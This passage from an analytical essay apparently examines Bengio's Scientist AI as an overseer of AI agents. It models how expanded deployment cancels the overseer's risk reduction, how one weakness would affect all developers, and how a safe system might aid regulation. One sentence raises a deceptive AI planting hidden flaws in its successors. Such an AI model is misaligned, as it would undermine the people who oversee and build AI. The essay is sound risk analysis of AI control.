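| Three adopt it and run three times as many agents | 28.1% |

The fourth row shows the effect of an overseer that has fallen behind the agents it checks. The last three rows show what happens if developers respond to the added safety by deploying more agents. Deploying twice as many agents, each with half the risk, brings total risk almost back to its original level, and deploying three times as many raises it above that level. In general, an overseer that removes a share s of each agent's risk no longer lowers total risk once deployment grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − s). If it removes 80% of the risk, the benefit disappears when deployment grows about fivefold.

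Deployment is quite likely to increase, because AI is partly held back by mistrust. Andrew Forde of the accounting firm KPMG told Patriquin that the gap in trust is widening, and RAND argued in a March report that investing in trust could spur adoption. The extra uses might also be more dangerous than the existing ones. When Wiblin suggested the military and banking as possible markets, Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to fields like these, where reliability matters most. If each additional unit of activity carries a 5% risk even with the overseer, the three developers would cancel the benefit by deploying only 50% more.

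The risk assessment should count only the extra deployment that the overseer causes against it. If the three developers would have doubled their use of agents anyway, total risk without the overseer would have been 33.7%, and the overseer lowers it by about 11 percentage points. To tell whether the overseer caused the increase, an analyst could compare how quickly similar companies expand their use of agents with and without it.

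Any weakness in the overseer would probably affect all three developers. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to work perfectly or not at all. Total risk is then either 9.8% or 22.6%, with an average close to the 16.4% in the table. But if the developers trust the overseer and double their deployment, total risk rises to 33.7% if it fails. They would do better to test it before they expand, since trusting an untested overseer could lead them to deploy more AI without protection.

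### Using a safe system to restrict agents

Ord suggests that AI that isn't an agent could be used to make agents safer and to let governments outlaw advanced agents. These uses would give a predictor influence beyond its own sales. LawZero expects Scientist AI to contribute to safety research, for example by generating hypotheses. If companies automate AI research, Bengio particularly wants them to use an honest system, because a deceptive one could plant hidden flaws in its successors.

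The effect on regulation could be larger. Bengio thinks governments would find it easier to demand proof of safety if a competent, demonstrably safe system already existed. Suppose a law would make all five developers switch to an approach with a 1% risk each, lowering total risk from 22.6% to 4.9%. If the existence of Scientist AI raises the chance of such a law by 10 percentage points, it lowers expected risk by about 1.8 points, even if nobody has bought it yet.

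That estimate assumes the law would cover every developer. Bengio hopes that a coalition of middle powers will fund safe AI, agree not to use it to dominate others and share the benefits. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. If the coalition's rules reached only three of the five developers in the example, the other two would still carry a combined risk of 9.8%. Bengio answers that unusually reliable AI would give the coalition something to bargain with, but it would have little to offer if its system were too weak to interest the United States and China.
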